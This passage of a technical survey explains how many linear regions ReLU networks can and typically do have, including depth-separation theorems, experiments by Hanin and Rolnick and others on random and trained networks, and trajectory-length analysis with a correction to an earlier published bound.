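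Narrow layers lower the limit. If a layer has fewer neurons than the network has inputs, its outputs cannot vary in as many dimensions as the inputs did, and no later layer can restore what it has lost. Montúfar therefore replaced n₀ in each layer's factor with the smallest width so far, counting the inputs. Serra and colleagues went further by noticing that only neurons that are on pass anything forward. Take four inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each:

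| First-layer neurons that are on | Patterns | What the second layer receives | Parts it can make of each region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | a single point | 1 | 1 |
| one | 2 | points on a line | 3 | 6 |
| both | 1 | points in a plane | 4 | 4 |

The total is 11, whereas Montúfar's version allows 4 × 4 = 16. In general, their bound adds up the products

C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

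over all whole numbers j₁ to j_L for which each j_l lies between 0 and the smallest of n₀, n_l and the differences n_i − j_i for the earlier layers. In the proof, j_l stands for the number of neurons that are off in layer l. A bottleneck near the input does the most damage. If the first layer has only one neuron, for example, the boundaries of all later neurons are parallel.

The exact maximum number of regions is known for networks with one hidden layer. It is also known for networks with one input and at least three neurons in every hidden layer, where it is (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1) and n₁, …, n_L are the numbers of neurons in the hidden layers. For other architectures, *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) lists sharp results for single-layer maxout, convolutional and graph convolutional networks, and upper and lower bounds for deeper ones.

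### Three layers of 32 neurons

With two inputs, a layer of 32 neurons can cut the plane into up to 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 regions. The bounds for 96 neurons are as follows.

| Architecture and bound | Calculation | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 96, exact maximum | 1 + 96 + 4,560 | 4,657 |
| Three layers of 32, lower bound of Pascanu and colleagues | 16² × 529 | 135,424 |
| Three layers of 32, lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues | 16⁴ × 529 | 34,668,544 |
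| Three layers of 32, lower bound of Serra and colleagues | 17⁴ × 529 | 44,182,609 |
| Three layers of 32, upper bound | 529³ | 148,035,889 |

All three upper bounds coincide here because, with only two inputs, the layers are too wide for the refinements to matter. The true maximum is between 44 million and 148 million. Each further layer of 32 units multiplies the best lower bound by 289 and the upper bound by 529, so the ratio between them nearly doubles.

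A single layer would need at least 9,400 neurons to reach 44 million regions. Comparing the networks by neuron count somewhat favors the deep one, which has 2,241 weights and biases, while the single layer of 96 neurons has 385. But even a single layer with 2,241 parameters, which has 560 neurons, can have at most 157,081 regions, about 280 times fewer than 44 million.

### Composing the tent

The tent function t(x) is the simplest folding layer. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so t(t(x)) forms a complete tent over that half of the interval. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, t(x) falls from 1 back to 0, so t(t(x)) forms the mirror image of that tent over the other half. Composing two tent functions therefore gives four linear pieces with slopes of 4 and −4. Each further composition with t doubles both the number of pieces and their steepness.

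Applying the tent function k times gives a sawtooth with 2^k pieces between 0 and 1. A network with k hidden layers of two neurons each can compute it, using 2k neurons in total. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each neuron can change the slope at only one point, so the same function needs at least 2^k − 1 neurons. For k = 20, the deep network uses 40 neurons, while the one with a single hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575. Since every tent is the same, a recurrent network, which applies one set of weights repeatedly, can compute the sawtooth with a number of parameters that doesn't grow with k.

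### When too few pieces means a bad approximation

The comparison so far is about computing a function exactly, but a network with too few pieces for that may still approximate the function well. For example, a function with a million ripples of height 0.001 has at least a million pieces, yet a straight line stays within 0.001 of it. Telgarsky showed that networks with far too few pieces cannot even approximate the sawtooth, whose teeth all have height 1.

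Place n = 2^k points at 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n, and label them 0, 1, 0, 1 in turn. The sawtooth equals 0 at every point labelled 0 and 1 at every point labelled 1, so it classifies them all correctly with the threshold 1/2. Now take any function with s straight pieces:

1. Each piece crosses the threshold at most once. Even if the function may also jump between pieces, it crosses at most 2s − 1 times, so it gives constant labels on at most 2s intervals.
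2. Intervals that contain one or two of the points account for at most 4s points altogether. At least n − 4s points therefore lie in intervals with three or more.
3. In those intervals the true labels alternate while the function's label stays the same, so it gets at least a third of the points wrong.

The share of errors is therefore at least (n − 4s)/(3n). With k = 10, a network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 101 pieces, so it mislabels at least 20% of the 1,024 points, whatever its weights. The deep network labels every point correctly with 20 neurons.

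For networks with l layers of m neurons, Telgarsky bounds the number of pieces by (2m)^l. Depth is in the exponent and width only in the base, so width is a poor substitute for depth here. To get an error below one sixth on the sawtooth with k = 23, a two-layer network needs more than 512 neurons per layer. With four layers, the same argument only rules out widths up to 16.

A later paper, *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016), extended the result to the average distance between two functions. For every k, its theorem gives a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons can approximate to within an average distance of 1/64. Where a tooth of the deep network's graph rises above 1/2 but the shallow network's output stays below 1/2, the triangle at the top of the tooth lies entirely between the two graphs.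 There are so many teeth that these triangles add up to a distance that does not shrink as k grows.

The deep network has fewer neurons than this limit only when k is at least 13, so the theorem is more about growth rates than about networks of ordinary size. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the separation appears even with one input. It therefore does not depend on the difficulty of functions with many inputs.

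### How much depth separation depends on steep functions

The sawtooth needs a slope of 2^k to fit in all its pieces. Few practical tasks obviously need a function that swings from 0 to 1 and back a thousand times over a short interval, and Hanin and Rolnick found that modest random changes to the weights destroy much of the pattern. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), Eldan and Shamir used a different method to find functions of d inputs that two hidden layers can approximate efficiently but one hidden layer cannot without exponentially many neurons. The steepness of these functions grows only like a power of d.

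For a decade, no one had proved an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the shallower network had two or more hidden layers. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) proved one for every additional layer. For any fixed number h of hidden layers, the paper constructs a function with slope at most 1 that a network with h + 1 hidden layers and width of order d⁴ computes exactly. Any network with h hidden layers and width up to 2^d/(2dh) has an average squared error of at least 1/24 when approximating this function on a suitable distribution of inputs.

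The proof reduces approximating the function built for one depth to approximating the function built for the depth below, and repeats this step once per layer. But the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin, and shrinking them to an ordinary range would make the function exponentially steep. Safran's result therefore has a scale problem much like Telgarsky's. For deeper networks, removing this problem while keeping the other regularity conditions would also settle long-standing open problems about Boolean circuits.

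Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, avoid large inputs by using only zeros and ones. They construct a function of n binary inputs that a network of constant width and depth n + 1 computes exactly. A network of width w and depth D can compute it exactly only if w^D is at least of order 2^n. This bound applies only to exact computation, because a threshold circuit of polynomial size and constant depth can approximate the function with exponentially small error.

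### Few pieces can still need depth

The number of pieces in a function is also a poor guide to whether a shallow network can compute it. The maximum of three inputs, max(x₁, x₂, x₃), has only three pieces, while three neurons in one hidden layer can make eight. Yet no network with one hidden layer can compute this maximum, however wide the layer is.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of x₁, x₂ and x₃ exactly. On the plane x₁ = x₂, the maximum has a kink only where x₁ and x₂ both exceed x₃. In such a network, the neurons that switch on or off at this plane change the slope by the same amount everywhere along it, so the kink must run across the whole plane or be absent from it. Mukherjee and Basu gave the first proof, but they overlooked neurons with the same boundary whose kinks cancel. Safran (2026) repaired this gap in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum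 in ReLU Networks*.

With more layers, a network can easily compute the maximum by comparing numbers in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair. Each comparison takes three neurons, and each hidden layer halves the number of candidates. For 1,000 inputs, this takes ten hidden layers, the widest with 1,500 neurons. Safran proves that a network with only two hidden layers needs a width of at least 0.1·d² for d inputs, which is 100,000 neurons when d is 1,000.

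A conjecture that Huchette and colleagues describe as open implies that no network with two hidden layers can compute the maximum of five inputs. Bakaev and colleagues have since disproved it, and researchers now know how to compute the maximum of up to ten inputs with two hidden layers. Whether two hidden layers are enough for eleven or more inputs is still open. Counting linear pieces cannot settle the question, because the maximum of d inputs has only d.

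### Many pieces, few free choices

The network can have up to 44 million regions, but their slopes cannot all be set independently. It has only 2,241 parameters, so the functions it can compute form a set of at most 2,241 dimensions. In the folding construction, the pieces are reflected copies of one another, and changing one weight in the last hidden layer alters all the copies at once. As Huchette and colleagues point out, a network that can make a certain number of pieces cannot necessarily represent every function with that many.

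Telgarsky measured how little freedom a network has by proving a limit on how well it can fit random labels. The proof uses a bound on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A network with 100 hidden layers of two neurons each can produce a sawtooth with about 10³⁰ pieces. For any 960 million points given random labels, however, Telgarsky's formula gives at least a 99% chance that every choice of the network's weights mislabels at least a quarter of them. The same architecture can fit the sawtooth's alternating labels at far more points, but only because those labels follow the one pattern that repeated folding produces.

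Pascanu and colleagues saw the ties between pieces as an advantage. They argued that deep networks would overfit badly if the pieces were independent, and that sharing weights lets a network represent functions that look complicated but have a simple underlying structure. Montúfar and colleagues also suggested that these ties may help deep networks generalise. Neither paper measured whether networks with more strongly tied pieces do better on new data.

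A task also may not need many pieces. Four straight pieces are enough to approximate x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.01. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise notes that Telgarsky's theorem proves depth is exponentially more efficient for some explicit functions, but not that practical tasks resemble those functions or that training would find the compact deep solution.

### With many inputs, one layer can have more regions

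The advantage of depth in these counts also depends on having few inputs. In the example with four inputs and two layers of two neurons, the limit was 11 regions, whereas four neurons in a single layer can make all 16 patterns. More generally, Serra and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many inputs as neurons in the whole network, a single layer has a larger maximum than the same neurons divided equally among several layers. As the number of these layers grows, the ratio of the deep network's maximum to the shallow one's approaches zero.

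This case arises with images because they have many inputs, such as the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. For inputs of that size, a network with one layer of 22 neurons can have 4,194,304 regions, while a network with two layers of 11 can have at most 2,449,868. The deeper network has a lower upper bound because later neurons can cut a region only in as many dimensions as the earlier layers have preserved.

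Raghu and colleagues had drawn a more general conclusion in favour of depth. They compared their upper bounds for networks with the same total number of neurons and found that the bounds rise with each added layer, up to a certain depth. But a higher upper bound does not imply a higher maximum, and with enough inputs the shallower networks have the higher maximum.

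## How many regions random and trained networks have

With two inputs, a network with three layers of 32 neurons can have more than 44 million regions, but it has only one if all its weights and biases are zero. In two papers from 2019, Hanin and Rolnick showed that random networks usually have far fewer regions than the maximum. Except in very narrow networks, the typical number of regions depends on the number of neurons and hardly at all on the number of layers.

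### Adding noise to the sawtooth

Hanin and Rolnick began with the best-known construction, Telgarsky's sawtooth network, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases. Most of the linear pieces in its graph disappeared, although the noise is small compared with the tent function's output weights of 2 and −4. They published the graphs from before and after but gave no count of the pieces.

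The tent function shows how small errors do this. A tent layer doubles the number of pieces only if every piece of the graph it receives crosses the height 1/2, where the tent folds. If each tent peaks at 0.9 instead of 1, with slopes of 1.8 and −1.8, then at x = 1/2 the first layer outputs 0.9, the second 0.18, the third 0.324 and the fourth 0.583. From the second layer on, this point is the bottom of a valley in the graph, and after four layers the valley no longer reaches down to 1/2. The fifth layer therefore doesn't fold the valley's two sides, and it produces 30 pieces instead of 32. With each further layer, more valleys stay above 1/2.

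### Along a line, the count grows with the number of neurons

The first theorem covers networks with one input and any straight line through a larger input space. If the weights and biases are random, the average number of regions on a segment is roughly proportional to the segment's length times the number of neurons.

The argument relies on counting how often a neuron can switch. If s(x) is the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs, without the bias b, then the neuron switches where s(x) = −b. This is where the graph of s crosses the horizontal line at height −b.

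1. Every boundary between two regions is a point where some neuron switches. The number of regions is therefore at most 1 plus the total number of crossings for all neurons.
2. Over a very short stretch of length dx, the graph of s rises or falls by |s′(x)|·dx. The neuron switches there only if −b is one of the heights the graph passes through.
3. The bias is random even once all the weights are fixed. If its probability density never exceeds a constant C_bias, the neuron switches in that stretch with probability at most C_bias·|s′(x)|·dx.
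4. If |s′(x)| is at most C_grad on average, adding up the stretches gives at most C_grad·C_bias crossings per unit of length.
5. A network with N neurons therefore gains at most N·C_grad·C_bias regions per unit of length, on average.

For example, if the biases are uniform between −1 and 1 (a density of 1/2) and the average steepness is at most 1, then 96 neurons switch at most 48 times in total over a segment of length 1, whether they are arranged in one layer or ten.

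Hanin and Rolnick also give an exact formula. For a ReLU network, the expected number of kinks in a stretch K is the sum over all neurons of

∫_K E[ |s′(x)| · p(−s(x)) · 1(x) ] dx,

where p is the density of the neuron's bias given all the other parameters. The factor 1(x) equals 1 if a chain of neurons that are on connects this neuron to the output, and 0 otherwise, because without such a chain the switch has no effect on the output.

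A network can have exponentially many regions only if individual neurons switch on and off very many times. For this, a neuron's weighted input s must either swing repeatedly over a wide range, which requires steep slopes, or swing repeatedly within a narrow range that contains the bias. The sawtooth network uses steep slopes. The signal entering its twentieth layer has a slope of ±524,288. In a He-initialised network with one input, the squared slope averages only 2 in every layer, because the weight variance of 2/n compensates for the neurons that are off. Neurons in the last layer therefore switch about as often as neurons in the first.

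This holds for reasonably wide layers. Hanin and Rolnick's upper bound on C_grad grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. That sum is 0.1 for ten layers of 100 neurons and 10 for twenty layers of two neurons, the shape of the sawtooth network. The theorem therefore does not rule out a very large average count for networks that are both deep and extremely narrow.

### The exact average for very wide networks

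Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, studied networks with one input, He-initialised weights and random Gaussian biases. They showed that the expected number of kinks per neuron, counted over the whole input line, tends to 1 as every layer becomes infinitely wide.

In this limit, a neuron's pre-activations at two inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. If their correlation is cos θ, they have opposite signs with probability θ/π. Kogan and colleagues track the correlation from layer to layer and find that a neuron in layer ℓ switches between x and x + ε with probability close to

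ε · (1/π) · √(2ℓ)·σ / (2x² + ℓσ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the biases. Adding this up over the whole line gives exactly 1 for every layer, so each neuron switches once on average. A switch affects the output unless every neuron in some later layer ignores it. For a layer of n neurons the probability of that is 2^−n, which is negligible when n is large.

The formula also implies that half the kinks in layer ℓ lie within σ·√(ℓ/2) of zero. With σ = 0.001, the value in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, that distance is 0.0012 for the third layer. At the start of training, nearly all the pieces lie near zero.

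The total number of regions is the same for almost every random draw of a network with one hidden layer, but it varies between draws of deeper networks, where an average can hide large differences. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth affects this variation more than it affects the average, but they did not prove it. Kogan and colleagues leave the distribution of the total as an open problem.

### More than one input

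*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* extends the theorem to d inputs. It assumes that no two connections share a weight and that four conditions hold:

- the weights have a continuous joint distribution;
- the biases still have a continuous distribution when all the weights are fixed;
- for every neuron, every input and every m, the average of the m-th power of the gradient's length is at most C_grad^m;
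- given all the other parameters, the joint density of any k biases is at most C_bias^k.

Then there is a constant T, which depends only on C_grad and C_bias, such that in any cube above a certain size

(expected number of activation regions) / (volume) ≤ (T·N)^d / d!

if N is at least d. If N is smaller than d, the limit is 2^N. The number of layers does not appear.

The proof bounds the number of regions in a square by counting their corners, since every region has at least one. A corner can be a point inside the square where two neurons' boundaries cross and four regions meet, a point where one boundary crosses an edge of the square and two regions meet, or a corner of the square itself. The line theorem limits the number of edge crossings to a constant times N. For a crossing inside the square, two neurons must switch at the same point, so two biases must take the right values at once.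 The expected number of these crossings is at most a constant times the area times the number of pairs of neurons, which is about N²/2. With d inputs, d neurons must switch together, and there are about N^d/d! ways to choose them.

For numerical predictions, Hanin and Rolnick use a heuristic instead of T. Inside each region formed by earlier layers, the next layer's boundaries are straight, and under He initialisation their slopes have the same spread in every layer. If each neuron contributes as many regions as a first-layer neuron would, a network with N neurons and d inputs has about N^d/d! regions over its whole input space, as with one hidden layer. For 96 neurons and two inputs, this gives 96²/2 = 4,608, close to the exact 4,657 for a single layer.

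The theorem is much too loose to give that figure. Gaussian biases with a standard deviation of 0.001 have a peak density of about 399. With that value, the constant from the proof allows over a billion regions in a unit square, whereas three layers of 32 neurons can't produce more than 148 million with any choice of weights. Scaling up all the biases by the same factor lowers the limit on local density, but it only spreads the same regions over a wider area, so the total number doesn't change. Setting all the biases to zero breaks the theorem's conditions, but Hanin and Rolnick prove separately that it can't increase the total.

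### Region counts while networks train

In the experiments, counts stay close to the heuristic both before and after training. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of several shapes on MNIST digit images until the networks reached 95% to 98% test accuracy. They counted regions exactly along lines through the origin and a training image, using 100 lines in each of six runs. Before training, the number of regions was very close to the number of neurons. It dipped slightly early in training, then rose. Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), it stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value.

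The number of regions followed the same pattern on planes through the origin and two training images. It began at about N²/2, fell a little and recovered. It showed no sign of growing exponentially with depth in these runs.

A network may not need many regions for MNIST because the task is easy, so Hanin and Rolnick also tried tasks where more regions should help. In one, they replaced a share of the MNIST labels with random ones, so that a network with three layers of 32 neurons had to memorise exceptions. The heuristic predicts about 96 regions along a line for this network. Networks that memorised more wrong labels had slightly more regions, but the number never changed by more than a small factor.

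The harder test used random points in the plane with random binary labels. To memorise them, a network must form a boundary that winds between neighbouring points, and extra regions help it do so. The network again had three layers of 32 neurons. It started with near the predicted 4,608 regions, whereas Montúfar and colleagues' folding construction produces 34.7 million with the same number of neurons, about 7,500 times as many. The count rose over 2,000 epochs of training, and it rose more when there were more points to memorise, except on the largest set, which the network essentially failed to learn.

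Hanin and Rolnick also varied the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights. With 5,000 points, no learning rate raised the number of regions above a small multiple of its starting value. The scale of the weights had little effect on the count, either at the start or during training, although Raghu and colleagues had suggested that larger starting weights would produce more regions.

### When the labels are too hard to learn

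In 2026, Qi and colleagues repeated the test with random points and labels, using the same three layers of 32 neurons but training for much longer. They counted regions only inside the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, which contains all the data. This at least partly explains why their counts start near 1,151 instead of 4,608. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

| Training points | Start | 1,000 epochs | 10,000 epochs | 50,000 epochs |
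|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,784 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 2,730 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,233 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,360 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 97 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 44 | 68 | 41 |

The count rises with up to 2,000 points and collapses with 5,000 or more. Qi and colleagues call this reduced use of regions on harder tasks "expressivity saturation". In the table, the network loses most of the regions it started with, whereas the term suggests a count that levels off at a ceiling. At 10,000 points the network does not form a useful decision boundary. Every neuron that switches somewhere in the square adds at least one region, so with 41 regions, at most 40 of the 96 neurons still switch there.

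The number of regions probably collapses because training fails. The network has about 2,200 weights and biases, and the collapse begins between 2,000 and 5,000 points. If a network cannot memorise random labels, it can do little better than predict the same value for every point, and a constant function needs only one region.

Changing the training method reduced the fall in the number of regions but did not prevent it. With 5,000 points, the count after 10,000 epochs was 452 in the standard setting, 579 with Xavier initialisation and 962 with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the optimiser used elsewhere. With 10,000 points, a network with an added residual connection still had only 115 regions. On tasks with a learnable pattern, the count rose, from 1,151 to 1,725 in 100 epochs on two interlocking crescents, and from 1,154 to 2,505 on a task with five classes.

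These results are largely compatible with the slight rise reported in 2019. In both studies, the count rises when the network can memorise the points, except on the hardest task, where training fails. The highest average in the 2026 experiment, 4,341 regions, is less than four times the starting value. However, Hanin and Rolnick reported no collapse with 5,000 points at their usual learning rate, whereas Qi and colleagues found a steep one. Qi and colleagues trained for up to 25 times as many epochs, with batches of 32 examples instead of 128, and their count would also fall if boundaries moved out of the square. No experiment has separated these possible causes.

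In the 2026 data, the starting region counts have a standard deviation of at most 3 across the five runs, much less than independent random draws should give. The runs may have shared their starting weights, which would make them weaker evidence than five separate networks.

Qi and colleagues also measured how hard it is to learn a function with a known number of pieces. They trained networks with three equal layers to fit piecewise linear functions of one input and accepted a fit if the error never exceeded 0.02. For a target with 16 pieces, the upper bound on pieces rules out only networks with fewer than five neurons, but the smallest network that reliably succeeded had 144. No network succeeded on targets with 24 or 32 pieces, even with 192 neurons. The upper bound therefore greatly underestimates the network size that ordinary training needs.

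### Limits of the evidence

The theorem holds for any distribution of weights that meets its conditions, including the distribution after training. But the constants C_grad and C_bias can grow during training, which raises the limit on the number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick say that nothing guarantees these constants stay bounded. For example, if training always moves a neuron's kink to x = 1/2, the bias is almost exactly −w/2 for a given weight w, so its density has a very high peak and C_bias becomes very large. Hanin and Rolnick believe that C_grad stays bounded in extremely wide networks, whose weights barely move during training, but they had not checked all the details.

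The experiments used small networks. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues point out in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* that earlier measurements covered only fully connected networks and small convolutional ones. They also question whether every region contributes meaningful nonlinearity. Two neighbouring regions with almost the same slope add as much to the count as two with very different slopes.

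Lines and planes are also a very small part of an image's input space. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so for a network with 192 neurons the theorem allows 2^192 regions per unit of volume, one for every possible activation pattern. The evidence for low counts on MNIST therefore comes entirely from these slices. Most of them pass through the origin, where an untrained network's regions are concentrated. Farther out, its regions are approximately infinite cones. During training, the biases grow and finite regions spread outwards, which may not change the total count.

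Hanin and Rolnick conclude that depth may help more by making networks easier to train than by making them more expressive. Their counts support the narrower claim that deep networks usually have no more regions than shallow networks with the same number of neurons. But having the same number of regions doesn't mean that two networks can compute the same functions. A network with one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three inputs, even though that function has only three linear regions.

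### Forcing a network to keep its regions

Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, accept that random networks have few regions, but treat this as a fault and argue that gradient descent cannot easily correct it. If a neuron's pre-activation is far from zero on all the data, a tiny change to the weights does not switch the neuron on or off, so the region count stays the same and provides no gradient for the optimiser to follow.

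Their network has four neurons per layer. Two form a tent function, a third keeps a running sum of all the tent waves so far, and the fourth supplies the bias. They train the position a of each tent's peak, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and calculate the weights from it. A network with d layers has exactly 2^d linear pieces for every choice of peaks, so training cannot reduce the number.

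The sum makes the waves useful. If t is the ordinary tent, then

x − t(x)/4 − t(t(x))/16 − t(t(t(x)))/64 − …

converges to x² between 0 and 1. Moving the peaks gives other convex curves. Milkert and colleagues prove that the limit can be smooth only if the size s of each wave follows from the peaks by the rule

s_{i+1} = s_i · (1 − a_{i+1}) · a_{i+2}.

When every peak is at 1/2, each wave is a quarter the size of the one before, as in the formula for x². After this "pretraining", ordinary training adjusts the weights freely and no longer enforces the number of pieces.

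Such networks do not contradict the average-count theorems, because those theorems require the biases to stay random once the weights are fixed, and here the weights determine the biases exactly.

Milkert and colleagues tested 30 trained networks of each type on 500 points from simple curves. Each network had five hidden layers and therefore 32 pieces. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Start and training | Best on x³ | Average on x³ | Best on x¹¹ |
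|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random start | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻² | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 32 pieces at the start, ordinary training | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 32 pieces kept in pretraining | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 32 pieces kept, with the smoothness rule | 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The average for the random start is poor mainly because about half of those networks collapsed, with a whole layer switched off. Comparing the best runs is fairer, and there the full method reduces the error on x³ by a factor of about 270. The full method was also more accurate between the training points. Trained on only ten points of x³, it had a best error of 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ on ten unseen points, against 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the random start.

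The number of pieces explains only part of this gain. The last three rows all start with 32 pieces, but on x¹¹ their best errors differ by a factor of 21, and the first of them barely beats the random start. The method also builds in a convex, nearly smooth shape that suits these curves. With 20 neurons, these networks are too small to show the benefit of exponential growth. Even the rule of one kink per neuron, which is exact only for very wide layers, would give 21 pieces.

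For functions that are not convex or have several inputs, Milkert and colleagues combine several of these small networks. They replaced the final layers of VGG16, an image classifier, with such combinations and retrained those layers on ImageNet. The modified network was ahead early in training, but both versions finished with about the same accuracy, slightly above 73.3%. The researchers concluded that very precise decision boundaries may not matter much for this kind of classification.

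## Trajectory length: how much a network stretches a curve

Trajectory length, unlike a region count, depends on how steep the slopes are. Take a curve x(t) in the input space, with t running from 0 to 1, and follow the network's output z(t) as the input moves along it. The output traces a second curve, whose arc length is

∫₀¹ ‖dz/dt‖ dt,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The same formula works for a hidden layer if z(t) lists the outputs of its neurons. Dividing the result by the length of the original curve gives the length distortion.

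A ReLU network is piecewise linear along a straight line, so the integral becomes a sum over the pieces. If u is a vector of length 1 along the line and the network has slope matrix J on a piece, the network stretches that piece by a factor of ‖Ju‖. The length distortion is the average of these factors, weighted by the length of each piece. If the output retraces part of its path, that part counts each time, so the tent applied k times has a distortion of 2^k.

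### The claim of exponential growth

Raghu and colleagues proposed trajectory length in 2017 as the quantity that ties their other measures of expressivity together. They studied random networks with k neurons per layer and weights of variance σ_w²/k, so that He initialisation corresponds to σ_w = √2. According to their theorem for ReLU networks, the average length in layer d is at least of order

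(σ_w·√k / √(k + 1))^d

times the length of the input curve. If σ_w is above 1 and the layers are reasonably wide, this bound grows exponentially with depth and hardly depends on width.

The proof follows a tiny step along the curve from one layer to the next:

1. Let z be a point's position in one layer and δz a tiny step away from it. The proof uses only the part of δz perpendicular to z, because the random weights that act on this part are independent of those that decide which neurons are on. The theorem therefore excludes straight lines running out from the origin.
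2. Each neuron that is on turns the perpendicular part into a random number whose variance is σ_w²/k times the part's squared length.
3. About half of the k neurons are on, so the squared length changes by a factor of about σ_w²/2, and the length by about σ_w/√2.
4. To repeat the argument in the next layer, the proof again keeps only the perpendicular part of the new step. The inequality for this costs another factor of √2.

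Apart from a term that vanishes quickly as the width grows, each layer therefore contributes a guaranteed factor of σ_w·√k / (2·√(k + 1)). Raghu and colleagues dropped the 2 in the last line of the proof, treating it as a negligible constant. That would be harmless for a single layer, but the bound raises this factor to the power d, so dropping the 2 inflates the bound by a factor of 2⁵⁰ after 50 layers.

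### The missing 2 and the exact average

Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, pointed out the error, which Raghu and colleagues confirmed in correspondence. By then, Price and Tanner (2019), in *Trajectory growth lower bounds for random sparse deep ReLU networks*, had already restated the faulty version. Hanin and colleagues also went beyond lower bounds and calculated the average itself. Under He initialisation, the expected length distortion is approximately

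C · √(n_out/n_in) · exp(−(5/8)·Σ 1/width),

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs and the sum runs over the hidden layers. C depends only on the number of outputs. It is 0.95 for five outputs and approaches 1 as the number grows.

The derivation is short because a Gaussian weight matrix has the same distribution in every direction. In each layer, a short piece of the curve stretches by a random factor whose distribution doesn't depend on the piece's position, its direction or the factors in earlier layers. If each layer has n neurons, the squared factor is 2/n times a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables, one for each neuron that is on. On average n/2 neurons are on, so the squared factor has mean 1, and its variance is 5/n. The square root of a quantity with mean 1 and a small variance v averages about 1 − v/8. Each layer therefore multiplies the average length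 by about 1 − 5/(8n), and the product over all layers gives the exponential in the formula. Random variation makes the average length slightly smaller even though He initialisation keeps the average squared length constant.

For a network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden layers of 100 neurons and 100 outputs, the sum of 1/width is 0.5, so the formula gives exp(−0.3125), or about 0.73. Under the faulty bound, the length would grow by a factor of about 2²⁵, or 34 million. The table below compares the bounds with the actual average in the last hidden layer for three weight sizes. The table includes the factor √(k/(k + 1)), which lowers 34 million to 26 million.

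| σ_w | Bound as published | Bound with the 2 restored | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| √2 (He) | 26 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.73 |
| 2 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.78 | 25 million |

The published lower bound exceeds the true value in every row, so it cannot be correct. The repaired bound holds but is far too low to be informative.

The formula is exact only if the output weights have variance 1/n, because the output layer has no ReLU to discard half of the signal. Hanin and colleagues define them with variance 2/n, like the other weights, which makes the average √2 times larger, or about 1.03 in the example. The factor of √2 occurs only once, whatever the depth, so it doesn't affect their conclusion.

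The average distortion does not show how much individual networks vary. In the example, the average squared distortion in the last hidden layer is at most 1, so at most one random draw in a hundred stretches the curve tenfold or more. The variation matters more in networks that are deeper than they are wide. With ten inputs and 50 hidden layers of ten neurons each, the average distortion falls to about 0.04, although the average squared stretch of a short piece of the curve is still 1. Most draws shrink the curve a great deal, and a few stretch it.

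Hanin and colleagues checked the formula on networks with five inputs and five outputs, drawing the weights 500 times for each architecture. The average distortion stayed below 0.95 and fell with depth, faster in narrower networks. In preliminary tests, convolutional networks with 768 inputs and five outputs had an average distortion of about 0.08, close to √(5/768), and it fell slightly with depth. The average distortion also fell modestly in residual networks. Volumes shrink much faster than lengths. For a ten-dimensional patch of inputs, the paper's bound implies that the average volume after the example's 50 layers is at most about 0.00001 of the original.

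### Why larger weights restore exponential growth

For any positive c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). In a network without biases, multiplying all the weights by c therefore multiplies the signal by c at each layer of weights. With L such layers, the output and the length of any output curve grow by a factor of c^L. If the network has biases and they are multiplied by c too, the neurons switch at different places, because by the later layers the signal has grown by more than a factor of c and each bias only by c. But the average length distortion doesn't depend on the size of the biases, so it still grows by a factor of exactly c^L.

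The example has 51 layers of weights, including the output layer. Making every weight 10% larger multiplies the average length by 1.1⁵¹, or about 129, which raises it from 0.73 to about 94. He initialisation is at the boundary between exponential growth and exponential decay. Price and Tanner mention a common default well below that boundary, with weights uniform between −1/√k and 1/√k. This gives σ_w² = 1/3, so in wide ReLU layers a curve shrinks to about 41% of its length at each layer.

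Price and Tanner also measured the growth directly by sending a straight line between two MNIST images through 100 random networks with layers of 784 neurons. With σ_w = 2, the length grew by a factor of about 1.5 per layer, close to the theoretical √2. When they set about half the weights to zero, the length stayed constant. With σ_w = 6, it grew exponentially even with 90% of the weights at zero. Gaussian, uniform and discrete weights gave matching results when their variances were equal.

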